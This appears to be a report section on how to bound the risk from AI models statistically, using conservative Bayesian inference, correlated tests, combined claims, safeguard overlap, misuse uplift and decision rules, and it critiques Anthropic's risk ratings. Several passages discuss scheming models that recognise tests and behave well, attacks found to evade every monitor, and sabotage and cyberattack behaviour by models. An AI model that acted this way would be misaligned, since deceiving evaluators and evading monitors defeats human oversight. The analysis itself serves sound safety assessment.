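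Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, explain why convenient priors do more harm in safety work than in other fields. They do little harm when there are many failures to learn from, but catastrophic failures are rare, and engineers who see one normally redesign the robot, which makes the old data obsolete. The remaining evidence is always a record without failures. An AI developer who retrains a model after a bad test and then tests it again is in the same position.

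Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made a rough estimate of how much evidence a developer would need to rule out scheming in an AI that outperforms the best human experts. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 15% chance that the early evidence will look good enough to bring the probability of scheming down to about 3%. To get from there to a total risk of 0.25%, the developer would need further evidence of about 13 to 1, meaning evidence 13 times as likely if the AI is safe as if it is not. The calculation uses Bayes' rule in the form

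odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Going from a probability of 3% (odds of about 1 to 32) to 0.25% (1 to 399) means reducing the odds by a factor of a little over 12. A reviewer who started from 1% would ask for only a fourfold reduction, and one who started from 20% would ask for a hundredfold reduction. Greenblatt also estimates a chance of around 40% that a control argument cannot supply even a tenfold update at a cost a company could bear.

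Clean tests can appear to provide evidence much stronger than 13 to 1. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives an example in which an assessor starts with even odds that an AI is misaligned and assumes that a misaligned AI would misbehave in 1% of tests, independently each time. About 1,000 clean tests then reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. The paper calls this safety case naive because the case assumes that the AI does not act strategically. If a misaligned AI behaved well in every test, clean results would be equally likely whether or not the AI was misaligned, and the odds would stay even.

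### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference removes the need to choose a complete prior. Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced it in 2011 for safety-critical software. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, considers every prior that fits them, updates each on the test results, and reports the least favourable answer.

In the running example, suppose the only belief the assessor can justify before the test is that the success rate has a 50% probability of being at most 0.1%. Infinitely many priors fit this belief. Some put that 50% at exactly zero and others spread it between zero and 0.1%, while the remaining 50% could lie anywhere above 0.1%. The assessor wants to find the lowest confidence that any of these priors would give, after 300 clean runs, that the rate is at most 1%.

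Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove that the worst prior puts all its weight on two points. Clean runs should do as little as possible to support the low rates, so the first 50% goes to the highest rate it can, which is 0.1%. The other 50% goes just above 1%. If it were any lower, it would count as acceptable, and if it were any higher, the clean runs would count more strongly against it. In general, let θ be the starting belief that the rate is at most ε, and b the limit in the claim, with b above ε. After n clean runs, the worst-case confidence is

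θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

With θ = 50%, ε = 0.1%, b = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.370 / (0.370 + 0.025), or about 94%. The next table gives the result for other starting beliefs and for the tolerable rate of 2%.

| Starting belief that the rate is at most 0.1% | Confidence that it is at most 1% | Confidence that it is at most 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 76% |
| 10% | 63% | 97% |
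| 50% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

A worst-case prior gives a probability that the claim is true, which the earlier confidence bounds do not. It can require more or less testing than those bounds. Zhao, Salako and colleagues consider a self-driving car whose developer wants 95% confidence that it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The standard method without a prior requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

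The method cannot support claims stronger than the starting belief. The worst-case confidence that the rate is below 0.05% stays at zero however many clean runs the testers add, because the assessor never ruled out that all the favourable probability is at 0.1%.

A single success reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, where it stays. This happens because the stated belief allows the favourable 50% of the probability to sit at a rate of exactly zero, and one success rules that rate out. To prevent this, Zhao, Salako and colleagues add a belief that the rate cannot be below some tiny value. For cars they use one death in 10¹⁵ miles, since a tyre could burst even if the software were perfect. In the running example, with this minimum set at 0.001%, one success in 300 runs cuts the confidence that the rate is at most 1% from 94% to 2%. The ordinary upper bound would rise only from 1.0% to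 1.6%.

An assessor can use a worst-case prior without believing it. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that this prior depends on the test results, so an assessor could not choose it before seeing them. But an assessor could have held it, because it is consistent with all the stated beliefs. A developer who finds it absurd has to state a further belief that rules it out and give evidence for that belief.

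### The wrong-prior fallacy

A prior that is worst for one question can be far too favourable for another. Suppose the assessor wants the expected success rate, which is the average of the possible rates weighted by their probabilities after the test. The worst prior for this question also puts half its weight at 0.1%, but it puts the other half at about 0.52%. A higher rate would add more to the average if it were true, but the clean runs would make it less probable, and the two effects balance at about 0.52%.

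Both points are below 1%, so an assessor who reuses this prior to calculate confidence that the rate is at most 1% will get 100%, when the correct worst case is 94%. Zhao, Salako and colleagues warn that mistakes of this kind always err towards optimism. This is because the right worst-case prior gives the least favourable answer of all the priors that fit.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to the probability that a system completes a given number of future uses without failure. The worst-case prior for this probability differs from the previous two. The table applies all three priors to the running example, each with half its weight at 0.1%.

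| Question the prior is worst for | Position of the other half | Confidence that the rate is at most 1% | Expected rate | Chance of no success in 300 more runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rate at most 1%? | Just above 1% | 94% | 0.156% | 70% |
| What is the expected rate? | 0.52% | 100% | 0.193% | 62% |
| Will 300 more runs be clean? | 0.39% | 100% | 0.186% | 61% |

A safety case therefore needs the first row if it compares the success rate with a limit, and the second row if it multiplies the expected success rate by the number of attempts per year. Whether a prior is conservative depends on the calculation that uses it, as with the cautious inputs discussed earlier.

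Salako and Muhammad also measured how much reassurance can come from the unjustified parts of a complete prior. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean runs are enough for 99% confidence that the next 46 will also be clean. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three ranges of failure rates, and used the worst-case prior consistent with them. The required number of clean runs rose to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they set the boundary between the upper two ranges.

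Lumping different kinds of failure together can also make a safety claim easier to support, so it isn't always the cautious choice. The 2026 paper by Salako and Muhammad considers a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. Suppose the assessor has stated beliefs only about the total failure rate, and the monitor fails once after a long clean record. If the log records only that a failure happened, enough further clean operation will bring the assessor's confidence back to 95%. If the log records that the failure was a false alarm, no amount of clean operation will do so, because the assessor's belief in a reliable monitor could have rested entirely on monitors that never raise false alarms, and those are now ruled out. In a control evaluation, an assessor can avoid this problem by stating a minimum rate for each way the monitor can fail.

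### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Developers replace AI models often and would like to count old test results towards the new model. Zhao, Salako and colleagues work out how much the old results can count when the assessor believes, with some stated confidence, that the new version is no worse than the old one. In their example, again a self-driving car, the assessor starts out 90% confident that the old version is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and that version has driven 69 million clean miles. They calculate how many clean miles the new version must drive before the assessor can be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

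| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Clean miles needed on the new version |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

An assessor who is 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one needs more than twice as many miles as the old version needed on its own. This is because the two assessments start from different beliefs. The assessor had direct grounds for 90% confidence that the old version's rate was very low, but has only a comparison with the old version as grounds for confidence in the new one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues advise against simply discarding the old evidence, though they think it useful to compare the results with and without it.

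More old evidence can even make the case for the new version worse. To see how, suppose that the running example concerns an old model, that the assessor is 90% confident that its successor is no more likely to succeed, and that the claim is that the successor's rate is at most 1%. The worst-case prior then has three parts:

- a 40% chance that both models have a rate of 0.1%
- a 50% chance that both have a rate just above 1%
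- a 10% chance that the old model never succeeds and the new one has a rate just above 1%.

| Clean runs on the old model | Confidence in the new model before testing it | Clean runs on the new model needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 371 |
| 300 | 70% | 230 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 283 |
| 3,000 | 17% | 504 |

The first few hundred clean runs help because they nearly rule out both models having success rates above 1%. After that, further runs mostly count against both rates being 0.1%, since a model with that rate has only a 5% chance of failing 3,000 times in a row, while a model that can never succeed is certain to fail every time. Probability therefore shifts to the case in which the old model was harmless and the new one is not. Zhao, Salako and colleagues describe such a record as "too good to be true".

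This reversal happens because the assessor has said so little about how the two models are related. If there is evidence that the new model's rate cannot exceed the old one's by more than, say, half a percentage point, the assessor can state that belief, which rules out the case that causes the reversal. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, count retraining as a change that calls old evidence into question, and suggest adding a direct belief about the new setting. They report that the benefit of old evidence then levels off. However, under the beliefs they state, it would eventually reverse here too, because those beliefs still allow a 10% chance that the system is perfect in the old setting and unacceptable in the new one.

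For dangerous capabilities, a new AI model is no worse than the last only if it is no more capable, and developers usually build new models to be more capable. An assessor who had been 90% confident that GPT-6 Astra would do no better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the AI Security Institute's hardened network would have been badly wrong. If the assessor's confidence that the new model is no worse is no greater than the starting doubt about the old model (50% in the example), the worst-case confidence in the new model is zero, however many clean runs either model has. The carry-over argument is easier to defend for small changes, such as a patch to a monitor, where the developer can say exactly what changed and why it should not matter.

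### Runs that may not be independent

All the results so far assume that the runs are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor state a doubt about this as one more belief. In the terms of the running example, let x be the model's chance of success on any one run, and λ its chance of success immediately after another success. The probability of n clean runs is

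(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals x, the runs are independent and this probability is (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is 1, every run has the same outcome, so the probability is 1 − x for any number of runs. Kaur described this second situation, in which the testers watch a single policy play out 300 times.

The table gives the worst-case confidence that the rate is at most 1%, again starting from a 50% belief that it is at most 0.1%. The doubt is the probability the assessor assigns to the runs being positively correlated.

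| Clean runs | No doubt | 1% doubt | 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 94% | 92% | 84% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 79% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | 72% | 33% |

If there is any doubt about the testing, a long enough clean record lowers confidence. A failure rate of 0.1% would probably have produced at least one failure in 3,000 independent runs, so a perfect record starts to favour the explanation that something is making every run come out the same way. For example, the tests might be unrepresentatively easy, or the grader might be missing failures.

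A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the bound on a system's probability of failure. In Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), 100,000 tests without a failure support a 99% confidence bound of 0.0047% if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent. A 0.35% doubt about their independence raises the bound to 10%, about 2,000 times as high.

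Testing can also be futile from the start. If the doubt about independence in the running example is 50% or more, 300 clean runs reduce the assessor's confidence from 50% to 43%. Such a large doubt would be reasonable because the example repeats each task ten times. Salako and Zhao advise assessors to gather enough evidence to exclude the pessimistic explanations before testing.

Confidence need not fall in this way if the assessor starts out believing that the model cannot do the task at all, rather than that it rarely succeeds. A model that cannot succeed will produce a clean record of any length. With a 50% starting belief that the model cannot do the task and a 5% doubt, confidence rises with more runs but never exceeds 91%. A few failures in a software test can also help in the long run, because they prove that the outcomes are not all the same. The assessor then needs many more clean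 runs, however.

Limiting the correlation is a more practical remedy. If the assessor can justify a belief that the correlation between successive runs is at most 0.5, then with a 5% doubt, confidence is 92% rather than 84% after 300 runs, and over 99.9% rather than 33% after 3,000 runs. Using a different task for each run would make this belief easier to defend, but it would not rule out a model that recognises every test.

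### Evidence for the starting belief

An obvious objection is that someone still has to supply the 50%. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing it on the record of similar systems that went through similar checks. For cars, they expect the strongest support to come from simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. A developer making a control argument may have something comparable, because it can check a rule that blocks all outgoing network traffic much more thoroughly than it can check the model. An inability argument has no such component, so its starting belief has to come from sources such as earlier models and easier tasks, both of which can mislead.

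Formal methods for eliciting expert judgement, which nuclear risk studies have used, can help. According to the 2026 paper by Salako and Muhammad, these methods make a judgement transparent and reproducible but do not uncover a pre-existing true prior. The 2025 paper acknowledges that conservative Bayesian inference reduces but does not remove the burden of elicitation, and suggests letting assessors give a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. The evidence for the starting belief also has to be separate from the test results, because a developer who cites the 300 clean runs as grounds for the 50% and then updates on the same runs has counted them twice.

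A developer can rely less on any one figure by reporting the smallest starting belief that would give the required confidence. In the running example, the table shows how strongly the assessor must believe beforehand that the rate is at most 0.1% to be 95% confident, after 300 clean runs, that it is within the tolerable 2%.

| Doubt about independence | Smallest sufficient starting belief |
|---|---|
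| None | 6% |
| 1% | 29% |
| 5% | 96% |
| 5%, with the correlation at most 0.5 | 11% |

Reviewers may disagree about whether the starting belief should be 20% or 70%, but the conclusion holds for either if independence is certain. With a 5% doubt about independence, the assessor would have to start out about 96% confident for the conclusion to hold, which is more than the 95% that the tests are meant to establish. The developer would therefore do better to look for evidence that limits the correlation than to argue about the prior.

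## From separate bounds to a deployment decision

A safety case usually depends on several claims all being true. In the running example, the developer may have to show that the 30 tasks cover the main routes to harm, that the testers drew out the model's full ability, and that the model did not hold back. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each claim. The assessor's confidence that all three are true depends on whether the claims would fail together or separately, which is often unknown.

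For k claims with probabilities p₁ to pₖ, the possible values are

max(0, p₁ + … + pₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ the smallest p

If no two of the three claims ever fail together, their 5% doubts add up to 15%, so the probability that all three hold is 85%. If they always fail together, the total doubt is 5% and the probability is 95%. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 85.7%, but that assumes the claims are independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) shows that both limits are attainable, so narrowing the range requires more data or another assumption, as with Manski's bounds.

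Doubts about confidence bounds can be added in the same way. If a risk estimate is the product of two upper bounds, each wrong at most 5% of the time, the chance that at least one is wrong may be as high as 10%. The developer can bring the total back to 5% by calculating each bound at 97.5% confidence. In the control example, the bound from six successes in 200 attacks then rises from 5.8% to 6.4%.

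### Small doubts in a long argument

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, show how quickly doubts add up. They applied Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases and judging confidence in them, to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim in this part is that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Monitoring must detect the attack within one day, staff must update the safety case within five more, and the developer must shut the model down within another day. Each step needs two probabilities, one for its claim given the evidence and one for a supporting assumption. A seventh probability is needed for the assumption that the three steps are enough.

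For 95% confidence in the whole fragment, each of the seven parts needs about 99.3%. Adding the doubts gives 99.29% and multiplying gives 99.27%, so independence makes almost no difference when every part is nearly certain. It makes a large difference when the parts are doubtful. With illustrative probabilities between 60% and 90%, multiplying gives 17% and adding the doubts gives zero. The smallest of the seven probabilities is 60%, so the full range is 0% to 60%. (Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but adding the doubts gives a valid lower bound without it.)

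Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3% to be extremely difficult to reach for any of these claims, and the fragment is only a small part of a full safety case. Even 95% could be too low for a catastrophic harm. The remaining 5% could, by the reasoning of Ord and colleagues, contribute more risk than everything the argument covers.

Under both methods, each claim a developer adds also lowers the result, which seems to penalise thoroughness. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors compensate by raising the figure by hand, but Barrett and colleagues consider this adjustment subjective. A developer who leaves a claim out still relies on it, however, so the shorter argument gets a higher figure without being any stronger.

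### Safeguards with a shared weakness

A developer can also use several safeguards, so that an attack succeeds only if it gets past all of them. Multiplying the miss rates is much more dangerous here, because it assumes the safeguards fail independently. Suppose one monitor misses 10% of attacks and another misses 20%. Then 2% of attacks get past both if the monitors fail independently, but 10% do if every attack that gets past the first also gets past the second. Without information about how the misses overlap, the share of attacks that get past both could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

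When events tend to happen together, multiplying their probabilities understates the chance that they all happen. This error is cautious if the events are claims holding true, but unsafe if they are safeguards failing.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often two AI agents' failures overlapped in 18,000 runs. One agent handed work to the other on retail and financial tasks, and fixed code checked whether each had followed its rules. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed in 90% of the runs in which at least one failed. Some of that overlap may have come from the first agent passing its errors on. But giving the second agent a different model reduced the overlap significantly, so sharing a model explains part of it. Once the models differed, choosing one from another company made no significant further difference.

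If two monitors each missed 10% of attacks and their misses overlapped this much, about 9.5% of attacks would get past both, compared with 1% if the monitors were independent. These agents were doing ordinary tasks, so the overlap could be smaller under attack. It could also be larger, because a capable model attempting harm can search for attacks that every monitor misses.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that if ten safety techniques always fail together, they protect no better than one. It recommends often choosing techniques with different weaknesses over more reliable ones that share a weakness. In the example, if a second monitor missed 30% of attacks independently of the first, 3% would get past both instead of 9.5%. Independence may become harder to find, though. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more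 alike as models become more capable.

Experts' judgements can overlap in the same way. Barrett and colleagues propose using language models to play a panel of experts and supply the probabilities for a safety case. This makes the procedure easier to repeat, but if the panel members all run on one model, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

### Measuring parts together

The Fréchet bounds are often too loose to use. The lower bound on the probability that k claims all hold is zero whenever their average probability is at most 1 − 1/k, as it is for four claims at 75% each. Bhardwaj and colleagues tighten the range by recording how often the parts succeed together.

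If three components each work 60% of the time, the chance that all three work could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. If tests also show that each pair works together 46.5% of the time, the range narrows to 33.0%–46.5%. For more components, a computer can search every combination of success and failure that fits the measurements and find the lowest possible chance that everything works. In a system with four stages, measuring the stages singly and in pairs gave a lower confidence bound of 24.6%. Adding the results for groups of three raised it to 41.2%.

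An analyst could instead fit a standard statistical model of how the components depend on each other. One common model gives 39.2% for the three components, but the true figure could be 33.0% with the same single and pair results. More data of this kind would narrow the interval around 39.2%, and if the true figure is 33.0%, the interval would eventually exclude it.

A developer can avoid the problem by testing the whole system. If a red team attacks all the safeguards at once, the developer can count the attacks that get past all of them and calculate an ordinary confidence bound without assuming anything about how the safeguards overlap. However, the bound applies only to the red team's attacks.

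Many inputs to a risk model, such as the number of attackers and the damage they might do, cannot be tested together. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) separates the uncertainty about each input from the uncertainty about how the inputs depend on one another. An analyst can then calculate the result assuming independence, assuming a chosen form of dependence, or allowing for every possible form. In Iskandar's worked example, analyses that ignored or simplified dependence gave narrower ranges.

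### Two models of misuse risk

The misuse safety case by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues combines its parts in an uplift model, built on the formula given earlier. To include the safeguards, the developer measures how long a red team needs to get harmful requests answered and adds that time to the attacker's work:

p₁(r/Q + E(r)) = p(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number an attacker would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the time spent evading the safeguards. The chance of success is p without safeguards and p₁ with them. Suppose 100 requests would take ten days without safeguards, and evading the safeguards adds 50 days. The attacker then needs 60 days to reach the chance of success they would otherwise have reached in ten. Fewer people will spend that long, so the expected harm falls.

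In an invented example, attackers make 20 attempts a year, a success does $1 billion of damage, and the assistant raises the chance of success from 1% to 1.5%. The uplift is 20 × 0.5% × $1 billion, or $100 million a year. If the limit is $200 million, the developer can release the assistant. But if the developer doubles its estimates of the attempts, the damage and the added chance of success to be safe, the uplift becomes $800 million and the assistant exceeds the limit.

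Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations this conservative risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. They call their own version a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and say developers should be cautious about a safety case that depends heavily on the model's details.

Cautious inputs can also fail to make up for an effect the model leaves out. The uplift model uses the same number of attempts with and without the assistant. If the assistant attracts new attackers and attempts rise from 20 to 40, the true uplift is (40 × 1.5% − 20 × 1%) × $1 billion, or $400 million. Entering 40 attempts in the formula gives only $200 million, because the formula assumes that all 40 would have happened without the assistant.

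*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, allows for this effect when estimating the annual risk that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. The model has six inputs: the number of people in each group of potential attackers, the share who could succeed at the laboratory work, the share who could succeed at the other practical steps, the share who would try, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

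Righetti then considers what would happen if AI systems crossed two thresholds. The first is crossed if a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by ten percentage points. The second is crossed if AI helps such graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. Righetti assumes that with this help, more people in some groups would attempt an attack.

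Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the estimates and gave their own. The table shows the central estimates before any new safeguards, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | Without these AI abilities | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
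| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's figures and reasoning, so the similar results are not independent confirmation. Their estimated ranges for some individual inputs did not overlap.

Reviewers also pointed out that the steps are correlated, since someone skilled enough to succeed in the laboratory is more likely to manage the rest of the plan. Righetti therefore raised the chance of success at the later steps. Changes to the inputs can also compound. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only science graduates' laboratory success rate is raised, to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness to make an attempt is raised, to one in a million. Raising both brings the figure above 100,000, so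 a sensitivity analysis that changes one input at a time would miss most of the increase.

The baseline estimate also shows how multiplying worst cases inflates a bound. The ranges go up to 1.4% for the chance of an epidemic and 10 million for deaths in an epidemic. Their product is 140,000 expected deaths a year, four times the 35,000 at the top of Righetti's combined range. The higher figure would be right if a high chance of an epidemic always went with a high death toll.

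A developer can compare trial results directly with a threshold like Righetti's. In the trial of mid-2025 models by Hong and colleagues, the upper end of a 95% interval for the difference between people with and without AI was a gain of about seven percentage points, below the ten-point threshold. The comparison is only rough because the people, tasks and time limit differed from those in the threshold.

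### Deciding with a range

Suppose the developer in the running example can defend a range of 0% to 3% for the success rate in deployment. Suppose also that each percentage point costs society $50 million a year and that delaying the release costs $100 million. Releasing the model is then worse than delaying it if the rate is above 2%, the agreed limit. The developer could also release the model only to vetted customers, which would lose $40 million of benefits and halve the harm.

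The table gives the costs in millions of dollars. The average treats every rate from 0% to 3% as equally likely. Regret is an option's cost minus the cost of the best option at the true rate.

| Option | Cost at 0% | Cost at 3% | Average cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 150 | 75 | 50 |
| Limited release | 40 | 115 | 77.5 | 40 |
| Delay | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A developer who uses the upper end of the range, 3%, chooses delay. One who averages over this prior chooses a full release. One who follows minimax regret, picking the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, chooses a limited release.

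A rule that uses only the upper end is easy to check and needs no prior. It also suits harms that society does not want to trade against money. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for authorising AI systems, keeps financial and non-financial harms separate and does not let business benefits outweigh an outright prohibition. But the upper-end rule ignores what a delay would cost if the true rate were low, and a loose bound can cause a needless delay. With these costs, the rule chooses delay whenever the upper end is above 2.4%, even if the excess comes entirely from combining worst-case assumptions.

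Averaging uses the whole range but needs a prior, and a uniform prior is no more neutral here than it was for clean test results. Even without a complete prior, an assessor can sometimes rule out an option. Losses in this example rise in proportion to the rate, so only the average rate matters. A full release is best if the average is below 1.6%, a limited release if it is between 1.6% and 2.4%, and delay if it is higher. If the assessor can justify only a 50% belief that the rate is at most 0.5%, the average is at most 0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 3%, or 1.75%. This rules out delay but doesn't determine which kind of release is better.

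Minimax regret needs no prior and accounts for the cost of delay, but it still depends on the upper end of the range. If the range extended beyond 6.4%, a limited release could be more than $100 million worse than delay, and the rule would also lead to delay.

### How strong the evidence must be

Kaur uses averaging to work out how much evidence a developer needs before release. The model is either unsafe or acceptable. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost if

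P(unsafe) × cost of unsafe release ≤ P(acceptable) × cost of needless delay

Dividing both sides by P(acceptable) and by the cost of an unsafe release shows that the odds of the model being unsafe must be at most 1/L. By Bayes' rule, the odds after testing are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio Λ, which is smaller the more the results favour an acceptable model. The developer can therefore release the model if

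Λ ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and the prior odds are even, release is justified only if the test results are at least 100 times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one. If an unsafe model fails 1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.5%, this takes 915 independent trials without a failure. An assessor who starts with a 10% probability that the model is unsafe (odds of 1 to 9) needs results that are about 11 times as likely from an acceptable model, which takes 478 trials.

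In the running example, 300 clean runs are 21 times as likely at a success rate of 1% as at 2%. If those are the only two possibilities, with even prior odds, the runs justify release as long as an unsafe release is at most 21 times as bad as a delay. Reviewers may disagree about both the prior odds and how much worse an unsafe release is, yet reach the same decision, because it depends only on the product of the two.

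A model that recognises tests can make the threshold unreachable. If an unsafe model has a 50% chance of recognising all the tests and behaving well, the likelihood ratio cannot fall below 0.5, as explained earlier. With even prior odds, the developer can justify release only if an unsafe release is at most twice as bad as a delay.

### When the range includes the limit

The range of 0% to 3% includes the 2% limit, so the developer may do better to collect more evidence before choosing. Under the uniform prior, a full release costs $75 million on average. If the developer could learn the exact rate before picking the best option, the average cost would fall to about $65 million. Perfect information would therefore be worth up to about $10 million, minus the cost of waiting for it.

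A point estimate hides this choice. A developer who reported only the midpoint, 1.5%, would see a rate below the limit and release the model. That figure would not show that the rate might be 3%, or that a $2 million study could be worthwhile.

The source of the range determines what to measure. In this example, the three percentage points come from an assumption about how much deployment could add to the test rate, so running the same 30 tasks again would not narrow the range. An outside team could try the tasks with tools that users are likely to build, or the developer could monitor a limited release. A result that lowered the upper end from 3% to 1.5% would make a full release the best option under all three rules.

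Barrett and colleagues propose a score for deciding which doubt to investigate next. Doubts about the logic of the argument come first, followed by those that might force a major redesign. Each remaining doubt gets the score

(weight × probability that it is justified + weight × gain in confidence if it is not) / (weight × effort)

In the seven-part fragment, resolving a doubt about whether monitoring would detect attacks in time raises confidence from 17% to 25%, while resolving a doubt about the shutdown step raises it only to 20%. The score adds probability and gain, so a doubt that is probably justified but hardly affects the conclusion could rank high. A calculation based on expected costs, like the one above, avoids this by accounting for whether resolving the doubt would change the decision.

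Srivastava's rules do not allow a developer to treat an open question as resolved in favour of safety. The developer can restrict the system in the meantime, or make the decision easier to reverse. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, an attack method that defeated every safeguard took three months to push the risk above the limit. A developer who could respond within a month would have had time to act. Such a response would come too late if the harm took only a few days, or if someone had already stolen the model.

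### What point estimates do better

Upper bounds are a poor way to compare options, because they depend on the amount of testing as well as the risk. Suppose one monitor misses six of 200 attacks and another misses 80 of 2,000. The first has a lower observed miss rate (3% compared with 4%) but a higher upper bound (5.8% compared with 4.8%), because it was tested on fewer attacks. A developer who has to install one of them now, and has no other evidence, should probably choose the first.

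Point estimates are also easier to score. A range of 0% to 100% can never be wrong, so its author learns nothing from the outcome. The forecasters who predicted the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues gave exact figures, so they could see how far off they were. Righetti notes that predictions about terrorism have often been too vague to score.

A best guess also lets a government weigh one danger against others. Righetti compares the estimated deaths with other public health priorities and concludes that the risk calls for targeted safeguards rather than an extreme response. The upper end of the estimate, 305,000 deaths a year, would be a poor basis for that comparison unless the government also used upper-end estimates for the other dangers.

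Decisions based on expected costs, however, need the mean, which can be much higher than a central estimate such as the median. Righetti's 14,000 deaths a year is the median of many simulated results. If those results follow a lognormal distribution, which Righetti uses for many of the inputs, a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000 implies a mean about four times the median, or more than 50,000 deaths a year. The NRC avoids this underestimate by comparing its limits with the mean, which has to be calculated from the whole distribution.

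## What published risk reports bound and what they only rate

Anyone outside an AI company who wants to apply these methods to a real model depends on what the company publishes. The risk reports Anthropic has published since October 2025 contain long arguments and some measurements, but their overall conclusions are in words.

### From "very low" to "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) began the series as a practice run. It found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Sabotage here means that a model uses its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* rated the risk from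 Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating to "low". That report covers Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model, Model 2, that Anthropic uses only internally.

The ratings "very low", "low" and "medium" have no numbers attached, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observes that they don't seem to have strict definitions either. He nonetheless thinks "medium" would be closer to the truth (Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Risk Report*). A reader can't tell whether the April rating meant a risk 10% higher than February's or ten times as high. In June, Anthropic corrected the summary of its Mythos 5 system card, which had described alignment risk as "low" where the body of the document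 had "very low". Two months later the official rating was "low", and readers had no calculation to check either rating against.

Anthropic attributes the August change to greater uncertainty after models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests, including the attack by Mythos 5 described earlier. It also says that its arguments probably still support "very low". The change is therefore a precaution, but nobody can say whether it is large enough. A range would have shown more than a one-word rating, which can only move up or down. If Anthropic had put the risk at 0.01% to 0.1% in the spring (these figures are invented), greater uncertainty might have widened the range to 0.01% to 1%. Readers would then have seen that the lower bound was unchanged and the upper bound had risen tenfold.

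Risk ratings given in words can still contradict each other. The August report treats total risk as the sum of several parts, and Anthropic rates one of them, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low". Mowshowitz points out that the total then can't be "very low", because a sum of risks is at least as large as each of them.

Anthropic has also had to raise its February rating of the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". It had learned that a setting switched off the filters that block dangerous biology requests for all traffic from its human-feedback vendors from May 2025 to April 2026. This affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog. The setting also stopped the system from recording which exchanges the filters would have flagged.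 Anthropic raised the rating even though it found no worrying misuse in the transcripts it had kept.

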